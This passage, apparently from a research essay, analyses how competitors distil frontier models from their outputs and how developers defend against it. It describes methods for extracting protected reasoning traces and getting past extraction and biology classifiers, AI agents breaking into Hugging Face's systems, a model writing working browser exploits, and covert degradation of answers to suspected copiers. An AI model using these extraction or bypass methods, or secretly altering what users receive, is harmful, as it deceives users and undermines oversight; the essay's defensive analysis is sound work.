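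Closed developers also hold some models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so open models can be further behind the best model in existence than behind the best one on sale.

### How much of the catching up is distillation?

Anything that helps developers of open models will shorten their lag behind the frontier. They read published research and buy or rent chips, and some build on other companies' open base models. Training also gets cheaper for everyone as methods improve. Nobody knows how many months behind a Chinese developer would be if it had never bought an answer from Claude.

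If computing power were all that mattered, the followers would probably be further behind than they are. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If leading developers increased their computing fivefold every year (an invented figure) and nothing else mattered, a developer with a tenth of their computing would be about 17 months behind. The measured lag is much shorter, so something else must be helping the followers.

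Epoch's analysis considers what could help followers more than leaders, because a method that both sides can use leaves the tenfold difference in place.

DeepSeek's research isn't obviously better than that of the leading labs. DeepSeek has invented some impressive ways to use less computing power, and a company with few chips has a strong reason to look for more. But the leading labs can test more ideas, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

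Followers can also rebuild a leader's methods without using its model's answers. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team came close to reproducing it with limited public information. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But rebuilding takes expensive experiments, and leaders also copy followers, which is especially easy when the followers publish their weights.

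Distillation mainly helps developers who are behind. Epoch estimates that matching the science scores of the Qwen models trained on R1's outputs would take several times more pre-training computing without distillation, and matching their mathematics scores would take orders of magnitude more. Those tests are narrow, but Olmo 3 offers broader evidence. It outperformed other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. From this patchy evidence, Epoch guesses that distillation shrinks the tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

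The amount of data collected is also evidence that the share is large. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and about 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into smaller models.

The best argument for a smaller share comes from Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch cites. He points out that a model usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to reason well across many kinds of task. A company that trains on a stronger model's outputs still has to build the practice environments and pay for those runs.

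Both arguments can be right. If distillation saved a factor of three, to use another invented figure, it would cover about half of a tenfold gap, since two threefold savings multiply to nine. That would probably make it the followers' biggest single advantage, but they would still need chips and good researchers. I think something like this is most likely, though it rests on Epoch's weak guess, not a measurement.

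GLM-5.2's uneven scores don't settle whether it was trained on stronger models' outputs, either. A model would be strong in science and weak at building exploits if it had learned from teacher models whose safeguards blocked the exploits, but also if its developer had trained it hard for popular tests or had run out of computing power for long practice runs.

### Who can run these models

A model's weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes. They nearly fill the memory of eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips, leaving little for the other data needed to run the model. A student model with 32 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single good gaming graphics card.

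CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that well-resourced actors pose most of the risk of misuse at the frontier, because running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing and expertise. Z.ai, which develops large open models, co-wrote the framework and has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

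The framework's argument is right about owning the hardware but weaker about using it. At advertised prices, a long attack run in AISI's tests cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus. A hosting company spreads the cost of its servers over many customers, so almost anyone can afford an hour of a very large model. However, the host may keep records or close the customer's account. Someone who wants to alter the model and leave no records with a host still has to get the servers and the expertise.

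People with one ordinary computer have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's performance on benchmarks within a year. But small student models lose a lot that benchmarks may not show. For example, OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse at recalling facts. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

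Falling costs help the leading developers as well as the followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves. A group with $1 million can now build what used to cost $2 million (the access effect), and a company with $1 billion can build what would have cost $2 billion (the performance effect). The richest developers therefore tend to be the first to reach new abilities, including dangerous ones, and everyone else gets them later.

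Distillation favors the follower, which gets the access effect, while the leader gets a cheaper way to do something it could already do. The leader still reaches new capabilities first, but it has less time before others catch up. AISI treats that time as a chance for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards.

The same lag also matters more as frontier models become more capable. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's fast revenue growth. If frontier models can't do a dangerous job, an open model four months behind them is harmless, but once they can do it well, even a model a year behind might not be.

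### Biology scores and a laboratory trial

Some biology scores already look worrying because they approach or exceed those of human experts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in OpenAI's August 2025 test of practical laboratory know-how, the best open-weight and closed models came within five percentage points of the company's estimate for human experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory problems.

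No one seems to have published an estimate of the lag in biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 biology questions and measured how often it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how useful the answers would be.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had novices attempt laboratory work with or without help from AI models. They found no significant difference between the two groups on the main outcome. This is the best available evidence of how much high-scoring models help beginners in practice, and it suggests that they help much less than their scores imply.

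A result like this can't rule out a modest benefit, which a trial can easily miss if few people succeed in either group. The trial also used models from mid-2025. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest at that time, has an ECI score of 147.3, and Kimi K2.5 passed it with 148.2 in January 2026. Assuming that general scores reflect ability in biology, the trial is a rough guide to the models people could download at the start of 2026, but a poor guide to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. No one seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

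### From a working exploit to actual damage

Cybersecurity tests can show real danger more directly, because the model's output can itself be a weapon. A report of 29 October 2026 on Epoch's page describes a test of GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is much stronger evidence of danger than a puzzle score, since the flaws were in software that people use.

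To cause harm, an attacker would still have to use the exploit on a victim before the victim's software was updated, and then do something with the access. AISI's simulated networks also lack active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so success there overstates how well a model would do against a well-guarded company.

Defenders can download the same models. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its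 tactics in a week.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that powerful open-weight models are already implicated in many incidents of misuse. The clearest case is AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. The people making these images didn't need a frontier language model or a copy of one, so a longer lag between frontier and open-weight language models wouldn't have stopped them. There appears to be no documented case of anyone making a biological or chemical weapon with help from an open-weight model.

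## Can a developer stop its model from being copied through its outputs?

A developer can make large-scale copying slower and more expensive, but it can't fully prevent copying while it sells the model's answers, because text that helps a customer can also train a student model. In October 2026, Anthropic claimed that new defences had cut the amount of data copiers take from Claude by 90 to 99%. Even if that figure is right, copiers may have lost much less than 90% of the benefit, since a small part of the data they used to collect can be enough to train a student.

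Developers can try to block copiers, withhold the most useful text, alter the text so that a student model learns less from it, or mark the text so that they can recognise a copy later.

### Shutting out the accounts

The simplest defence is to refuse service to copiers, which requires finding them. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell developers to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and for single subscriptions with as much traffic as an enterprise. Honest businesses can show similar patterns. For example, a company that launches an automated agent may go from no requests to thousands in a day.

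Similar behaviour across many accounts is better evidence, and Anthropic had already used it to connect the accounts in earlier campaigns. Anthropic announced new defences on 12 October 2026 in a post titled *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French account of the post, the company now blocks such networks of accounts faster and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began.

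That would be a big improvement on the summer, when Alibaba's campaign ran for three months. In September, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* had argued that developers probably recognised campaigns only in hindsight, and that judging related requests together in real time was an important unsolved problem. But even in two hours, a copier working at the average rate of Alibaba's campaign would collect about 130,000 exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

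A banned copier can come back with other accounts, so Anthropic has also tried to make repeated attempts harder and more expensive. It limits the usage of persistent offenders, and since 24 September it has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers. KultureGeek reports that the charge applies only to filters whose error rate Anthropic estimates to be below 0.1%. Honest customers whose requests are blocked by mistake still have to pay.

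Anthropic has lost revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the output price of Claude Opus 5.5, each trillion tokens would bring in $20 million, though input tokens cost less. Resellers and cloud platforms also earn money from this traffic, and some may be less willing than Anthropic to give it up.

### Keeping the reasoning out of reach

Anthropic considers Claude's reasoning the most valuable text for anyone trying to copy the model, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Customers normally see only a summary of it. But the full reasoning doesn't always stay on Anthropic's servers, because the model needs it again later in the conversation. Developers of closed models send it to the customer's software in a protected form that the customer can't read, and the software can return it with the next request.

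This protection has failed before. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* recovered full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, using a variant of an attack that co-author Alexander Panfilov had helped demonstrate in earlier work. The researchers reported their results to the companies. Google had already fixed the weakness in Gemini.

Anthropic's new rules restrict where protected reasoning can go:

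- With Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, developer accounts opened since 31 August can't change certain parts of the earlier conversation.
- Older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can't read traces from the newest ones.
- With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the trace.

The first rule did not apply to older accounts until November, when Anthropic extended it to all developer accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

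Someone copying a model can also try to get it to repeat its reasoning in the visible answer. Anthropic has trained two classifiers to recognise such requests, including indirect ones, and had its own staff and outsiders try to get past them. The classifiers cover Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Less capable models don't necessarily have them. That may leave a gap, since Z.ai's researchers used the older Opus 4.6 as a grader when Fable was too well guarded.

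Anthropic describes the system as about as robust as the one meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because the strongest jailbreak that Zhu and colleagues tested got most harmful biology questions past Claude's classifiers.

The filters' claimed false positive rate is below 0.1%, meaning they wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand innocent requests. If copying is rare, however, innocent requests could still make up a large share of those blocked. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are attempts to extract reasoning, and the filters catch 950 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they would also block 999 of the 999,000 innocent requests, so more than half of the blocked requests would be innocent.

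Mistaken blocks also add up over a long task. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked by mistake, an agent making 182 requests would have about a 17% chance of being blocked at least once. In practice, the mistakes probably affect the same few customers repeatedly, such as those who study how models reason.

### What the 90 to 99% measures

The headline figure refers to the amount of data harvested, but the more exact claim, quoted in The Straits Times, is that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. That count excludes the ordinary answers they can still collect and any grades Claude gives to another model's work.

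Anthropic measured the extraction on its own service, and no independent auditor has checked the result. The company can count only the extraction it recognises, so if some copiers switch to a method it can't detect, the measured amount falls even though the real amount doesn't. Copiers may also have moved to another company's model, as Z.ai did.

Cutting the number of tokens a copier collects doesn't reduce its model's ability by the same proportion either. By Epoch AI's rough figure for what MiniMax collected from Claude, a 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, still more than twice the number used to distil R1 into smaller models. A 99% cut would have left it with 1 billion, which might have weakened its model. But Muennighoff and colleagues got most of their student model's improvement from 1,000 well-chosen examples, so a copier with less data could recover some of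 the loss by choosing better questions.

Anthropic also acknowledges that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system. The figures come from the system's first weeks, when copiers had had little time to adapt. Anthropic could usefully follow up by using its own records to train two copies of the same student model, one on what a copier could collect before the change and one on what it could collect after, and comparing the results.

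The defences are still useful. A copier that needs ten times as many accounts to get the same data has to spend more and wait longer, and a delay of months matters when open-weight models lag closed ones by only three to seven months.

### What students still learn from summaries and answers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all replace their models' full reasoning with summaries. The summaries have uses besides preventing copying, such as making it less likely that a model's reasoning will reveal a memorised password. But they don't seem to protect the model's skills very well.

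*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* tested this on mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model as the student. One copy of the student learned from the full traces of an open-weight Qwen teacher. Another learned from solutions that a weak model wrote by expanding summaries of those traces. Immediately after distillation, the second copy did worse on the two harder tests. After both copies went through reinforcement learning, the difference almost disappeared, and both did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone.

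The likely reason is that the traces only have to help the student solve a problem occasionally. In the same experiments, distillation raised the chance that a student would solve a problem at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made the successes more frequent. An approximate account of the teacher's reasoning can be enough for the distillation step, even if it contains mistakes and doesn't match what the teacher wrote.

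The team repeated the test with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. It had full traces for the Claude and GPT models, and for those, students taught from summaries again performed about as well as students taught from traces. *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that students also gained a nontrivial amount of ability when they were trained on commercial models' summaries with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

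This is good evidence against relying on summaries to prevent copying, but it comes from small student models, older or smaller commercial teacher models, and mathematics, where a program can check answers during reinforcement learning. It is harder to automatically reward a student for a good laboratory procedure, so a copier may depend more on the quality of the teacher's text for such tasks. Poor summaries could then do more lasting damage to the student's performance.

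In many cases, however, the answers alone are enough to train the student. In the chemistry experiment, Llama improved by training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no separate reasoning trace to hide. A developer could remove steps from the answers, but a researcher who asks for a proof needs those steps as much as a copier does and would soon switch to a competitor that provides them.

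### Antidistillation sampling

A developer can try to make its model's text worse to learn from instead of hiding it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) describes the best-known method. A model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence. If some of them would harm a student model's training more than others, the teacher model can choose those more often.

To find them, the developer needs a stand-in for the copier's student, because it can't see the real one. It takes a small model, the proxy, and works out which tiny change to its parameters would make it worse at a chosen task such as mathematics. It then makes a second copy with that change. A token that the damaged copy favours more than the healthy one is a token that pushes a student in the wrong direction. For each possible next token $v$, the score is

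$$h(v) = \frac{\log p_{\text{damaged}}(v) - \log p_{\text{proxy}}(v)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change. For a small $\varepsilon$, this score is proportional to how much one training step on $v$ would raise the proxy's loss on the task. The teacher then draws its next token from altered probabilities:

$$\tilde{p}(v) \propto p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\, e^{\lambda h(v)}$$

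The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the poison, and at $\lambda = 0$ the teacher writes normally. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the values of $\lambda h$ are 0, 0.5 and −0.5. The new probabilities are about 45%, 44% and 11%. The second token is now nearly as likely as the first, although both were already reasonable choices for the teacher.

The defense also makes the teacher less accurate. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that at moderate strengths, a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy on school mathematics problems comes with a drop of roughly 40% in the student's. Few customers would pay for a model whose developer had made it a fifth less accurate to protect itself from competition. Running the proxy alongside the teacher also takes extra computing for every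 answer.

Some of the damage doesn't show up in accuracy. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method can make a model switch languages halfway through its reasoning, even when the question was in English and the final answer is right. This matters to people who read the reasoning to check the answer, though it may not matter to those who only want the answer.

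### How well the poison works against a real copier

Early tests assumed a rather passive copier, who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can call a defence effective without specifying three things about the attacker:

1. How many requests the attacker can make.
2. How many different questions the attacker has.
3. What the service lets a customer control and see.

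The first two differ because a copier can easily ask the same question again, while good new questions are hard to find. Anthropic changed the third when it stopped letting customers write the opening words of Claude's answer, starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Some other services still allow this, so a defence that works on one service may fail on another.

Even under the original assumptions, Libon and colleagues found that simple cleaning of the collected text significantly raised the student's accuracy. The copier does this cleaning on their computer, so the teacher's developer can't prevent it. *The Distillation Game* also found that antidistillation methods are much less effective against a student that gives more weight to the traces it can learn most from.

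Reinforcement learning weakens the effect of poisoning further. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* tested three strengths of poisoning, which lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three at first hurt a student model with half a billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on the two milder settings had almost caught up with the one trained on clean text. The strongest setting did lasting damage, but it left the teacher too inaccurate to be worth copying or selling.

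Poisoning its outputs could still help a developer if many copiers skipped reinforcement learning, but the serious ones don't. The companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude asked it for reinforcement learning tasks and had it grade other models' answers.

### Rewriting traces after the model has written them

A newer approach lets the teacher reason normally, then changes the trace before anyone sees it. This can preserve the teacher's accuracy, because the model has already reached its answer. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* uses this approach. In 2026 it compared the approach on general-knowledge tests with two earlier defences, antidistillation sampling and DOGe. DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer to keep its accuracy while moving its probabilities away from those of a proxy student.

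*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only the sentences in a reasoning trace that most influence the rest of the reasoning. Students trained on the altered traces did worse than students trained on the originals. The paper also requires the changes to be hard to detect, because a copier who can recognise the altered traces will throw them away.

This helps with the teacher's accuracy but not with the usefulness of its explanations. A step in an argument that would help a student model learn usually also helps a person follow the argument. If the rewriting removes that step, or replaces it with one that looks right but teaches less, a customer will find the work harder to check and may not notice why.

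These methods also protect full reasoning traces, which the largest closed developers no longer show. They would be most useful to a developer that wanted to show full reasoning again. A developer that shows only summaries and answers can degrade little of that text, because it is what customers pay for.

### Watermarks as evidence of copying

A watermark may help a developer prove that its model was copied, though it doesn't prevent the copying. In a common design, the vocabulary is split into two halves at every position in the text, using a secret key and the tokens just before that position. The model then chooses slightly more often from one of the halves. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the tokens from the favoured half and see that there are more than chance would produce.

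A student trained on a lot of marked text learns the same slight preferences, because fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever tokens the examples contain. The developer can then question the suspected copy and count the favoured tokens in its answers. If $n$ is the number of tokens, $g$ the number of favoured ones and $\gamma$ the share expected by chance, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

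Suppose a student picks favoured tokens 52% of the time instead of 50%. In 1,000 tokens, that gives 520 favoured tokens instead of 500, a $z$ of about 1.3. Chance alone would produce a score at least that high about one time in ten. In 10,000 tokens, it gives 5,200 instead of 5,000, and $z$ is 4. If tokens were independent, an unmarked model would score that high about once in 30,000 tests. They aren't independent, because real text repeats itself, so a careful tester would also run the test on models that can't have learned from the teacher.

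The watermark gets weaker if marked answers make up only a small part of the training data, and later training may weaken it more. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewording can break methods that depend on subtle patterns in text, as watermarks do. Many copiers already clean up or translate a teacher's answers, as Z.ai and the Shanghai researchers did, so they could damage a watermark without knowing it was there. If the teacher only graded the student's answers, the student has no watermark because it never trained on the teacher's text.

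A strong watermark result would link the student model to Claude's text, but it wouldn't show how the text reached the student. People post a lot of AI-written text online, and some resellers sell their customers' conversations. A company could train on thousands of Claude's answers without opening an account, and might not know where they came from. Claude's developer would need account records to show who had collected the text.

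The tester also has to test the company's own model. If a company secretly forwards its customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot and DeepSeek have done, then answers from its service will contain Claude's watermark even if the company never trained a model on Claude's outputs. The tester would have to run the model from its downloaded weights instead of using the service.

Finally, outsiders need to be able to trust the result. A developer that publishes its key lets others check the count, but also helps them remove the mark. It could give the key to an independent examiner instead. So far, Anthropic's public case against the Chinese companies has relied on its account records, not on watermarks in their models.

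### Changing a suspect's answers in secret

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend going beyond bans. One of the three immediate actions in their advisory is to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers, to make the data less valuable. According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggest that developers who suspect copying can limit the depth of the reasoning, vary the style, reach the same correct answer by a different route, or switch the customer to a less capable model without notice. Developers who have confirmed the copying can alter the answers without notice. The agencies add that developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they make such changes.

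There is a good argument for secretly weakening a copier's answers instead of banning the account. A banned copier knows to open another account, but one who gets weaker answers may not notice for weeks and may waste the money spent on collecting them and training on them. Some developers already secretly alter what customers receive. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which the service silently added made-up tool definitions to some sessions.

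But secretly giving suspected customers a worse model poses a serious risk to those who are wrongly suspected. If a developer blocks a request, the customer knows it and can complain or use another service. A customer who gets a worse model under the same name may blame their own software, publish a false test result, or act on bad advice. They can't appeal because they don't know about the change. Milder measures, such as giving the right answer in a different style or reaching it by different steps, do much less harm.

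Secret changes might hurt honest customers more than copiers. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. A small business usually has no such checks, so it would keep receiving worse answers after a well-organised copier had noticed and left.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly restricted some requests about language-model research, to keep competitors from using the model to build their own. Users noticed, and Anthropic withdrew the restrictions after two days. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Edwin Arbus, who manages Anthropic's relations with users, said it was a mistake not to tell them. The company promised to notify people when it blocks or redirects a request, but three months later the agencies recommended almost the opposite.

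Anthropic's policy of visible blocks seems better for customers who are only suspected of copying. Secret changes to the model are easier to defend when the evidence of copying is strong, particularly if an outsider can check how often the developer is wrong. Otherwise, every user has to wonder whether they are getting the unaltered model.

The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which here means adding controlled noise to the model's outputs. This has the same drawback as poison, because more noise protects the model better but makes its answers worse.

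### Small sets of harmless questions

Most of these defences are designed to stop companies from copying a model's general ability, which takes a lot of data, but someone who wants to copy a single dangerous skill may need very little data.

| | Alibaba's alleged campaign | The chemistry experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 151 million exchanges | About 5,000 answers |
| Text collected | Reasoning and answers | Ordinary answers |
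| Unusual requests | The same instruction every time to write out the reasoning | None |
| Similar honest customers | Few, if any | Students, teachers and chemical companies |

The campaign was about 30,000 times larger than the chemistry set. At its average rate, it collected 5,000 exchanges in less than five minutes.

In the campaigns it reported in February, Anthropic detected copying from the pattern of activity across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Someone sending only 5,000 questions doesn't need that many accounts, so there may be no network to detect. They also aren't asking for hidden reasoning, so the extraction classifiers won't flag the questions.

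A detector would have to pick out the attacker from everyone else who asks about chemistry. If one attacker is hidden among 10,000 honest customers with similar questions, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers would produce 100 false suspects. Banning everyone it flags would be unfair, and investigating them would take a lot of work, with few traces of the attack in the developer's records to go on.

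A 99% fall in data wouldn't solve the problem. If the fall applied to exchanges as well as reasoning tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave about 1.5 million, 300 times as many as in the experiment's set.

Restricting a whole subject may work better. Fable's cyber safeguards reportedly drove Z.ai's researchers away from the model, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* describes this kind of restriction as a sensible tradeoff. Fable 5.2 also blocks most biology research tasks, and Anthropic offers a less restricted version to organisations that pass its checks. But when Fable blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers instead. This is convenient for honest biologists, but it means that a copier collecting harmless answers may still get them from a very good model, though not the best one.

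Anthropic also can't, by itself, stop people from training on saved conversations or on outputs from resellers, older models and other developers' services. Even if a developer gave harmless answers in a dangerous field only to customers it had vetted, it would gain little if another company sold equally good answers to anyone.

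## Can open models be made hard to teach harmful skills?

Since nobody can fully contain a closed model's answers, the other option is to change the student model that an attacker would train on them. Developers of open-weight models could try to build them so that fine-tuning adds little dangerous ability, whatever text an attacker uses. Developers can leave dangerous material out of pre-training, remove the knowledge afterwards (unlearning), or train the finished model to resist later changes.

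Leaving harmful material out of a model's training data has worked best so far. But in the main test of this approach, the attacker trained the model on scientific papers, and a strong teacher model's answers may be much better for teaching harmful skills.

### Why unlearning usually comes undone

Unlearning starts with a finished model and two collections of text, one covering the subject to remove (the forget set) and one covering everything the model should keep (the retain set). The simplest method continues training with the loss

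$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

where both terms are the ordinary next-token loss. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. Other methods train the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it meets such text, or scramble its internal activity.

Test scores on the removed subject fall, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the change. Tse and colleagues cite work that undid the effects of leading removal methods with as few as ten examples, none of them about the removed subject.

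Tamper-resistant training tries to fix this by rehearsing the attack. The developer makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on dangerous text for a while, and measures how much ability comes back. It then adjusts the original so that the next rehearsal recovers less. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $A(\theta)$ for the parameters after a simulated attack, one version of the loss is

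$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}\big(A(\theta)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the developer cares about resistance.

The developer has to guess how the model will be attacked, and according to Casper and colleagues, existing methods train against only a narrow range of attacks. Inventors of these defences often report that they survive fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked them, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps, or updates of the model's parameters. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues still lists tamper resistance among the central unsolved problems for open-weight models.

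### Leaving the material out

An attacker can't restore knowledge that a model never had. To test this in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on all the data and the others on versions without text related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist words, which another model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. It flagged about 8% of the pre-training documents. A small classifier, trained on expert-labelled examples, could then check those documents and restore the harmless ones, using less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

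The team measured the result with a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where guessing scores 25%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, in which the model couldn't compare the choices, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

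The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of paper the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier defences lasted. The table compares filtering with circuit breaking, which is applied after training and scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous text.

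| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | No change | Failed quickly |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer also supplied | Failed | Failed |

The second row matters for honest users, who can destroy a safeguard by accident when they adapt a model to their own work.

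O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. That is encouraging, but these were small models that couldn't compete with good open-weight models of their size, so they had less ability to lose. The strict filter also removed many harmless documents, and a biologist might notice gaps that general tests don't detect.

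Filtering training data may not work as well for other models or other skills. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, and that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to say why. Filtering looks harder for cyberattacks than for biology, because the code that teaches a model to find and fix security flaws also helps it exploit them, and no developer of a programming model will leave that code out.

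### When the missing information is in the prompt

The main weakness of filtering, shown in the third row of the table, is that filtered models can still use information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. An attacker can therefore make up for some missing knowledge by giving the model documents or a search tool.

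O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. This is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a long task, where somebody has to know what to look for and combine what they find. Human experts search better than novices, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of whether large models that lack knowledge of a subject are similarly bad at searching for information about it.

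This weakness can be useful in closed models. A developer could sell a filtered model to everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for customers it has vetted. Developers of open-weight models don't have this control, because users decide what goes in the prompt.

### Distillation as a defence

Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so it can't help a developer whose model already exists. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) partly solved this problem by using distillation to make unlearning last.

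The researchers began with an ideal case. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities, until the two gave almost identical outputs on both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. But a student that started from random parameters and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

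So two models can behave alike but differ a lot in what they can quickly relearn. As a toy example, suppose a model's skill at Korean is $s \times g$, where $s$ is its stored knowledge and $g$ is a gate that controls how much of that knowledge it uses, with $s = 5$ and $g = 1$. Unlearning can bring the skill to zero by setting $g$ to 0 while $s$ stays at 5. A fresh student starts with both near zero, say 0.1, and copying a teacher that shows no Korean leaves them there. When an attacker fine-tunes either model on Korean, the first small step raises the skill roughly in proportion to $s^2 + g^2$. That is 25 for the unlearned model and 0.02 for the fresh student, so the unlearned model starts improving over a thousand times faster. Real networks are far messier, but training that only corrects outputs can likewise leave most of the underlying knowledge in place.

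Lee and colleagues then repeated the experiment with arithmetic, replacing the ideal teacher with models that had been through ordinary unlearning to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The fresh students again relearned much more slowly than their teachers, but the results depended on the teacher. One method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division but only 62% on addition and subtraction, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

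Training a fresh student costs a lot, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged parameters are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

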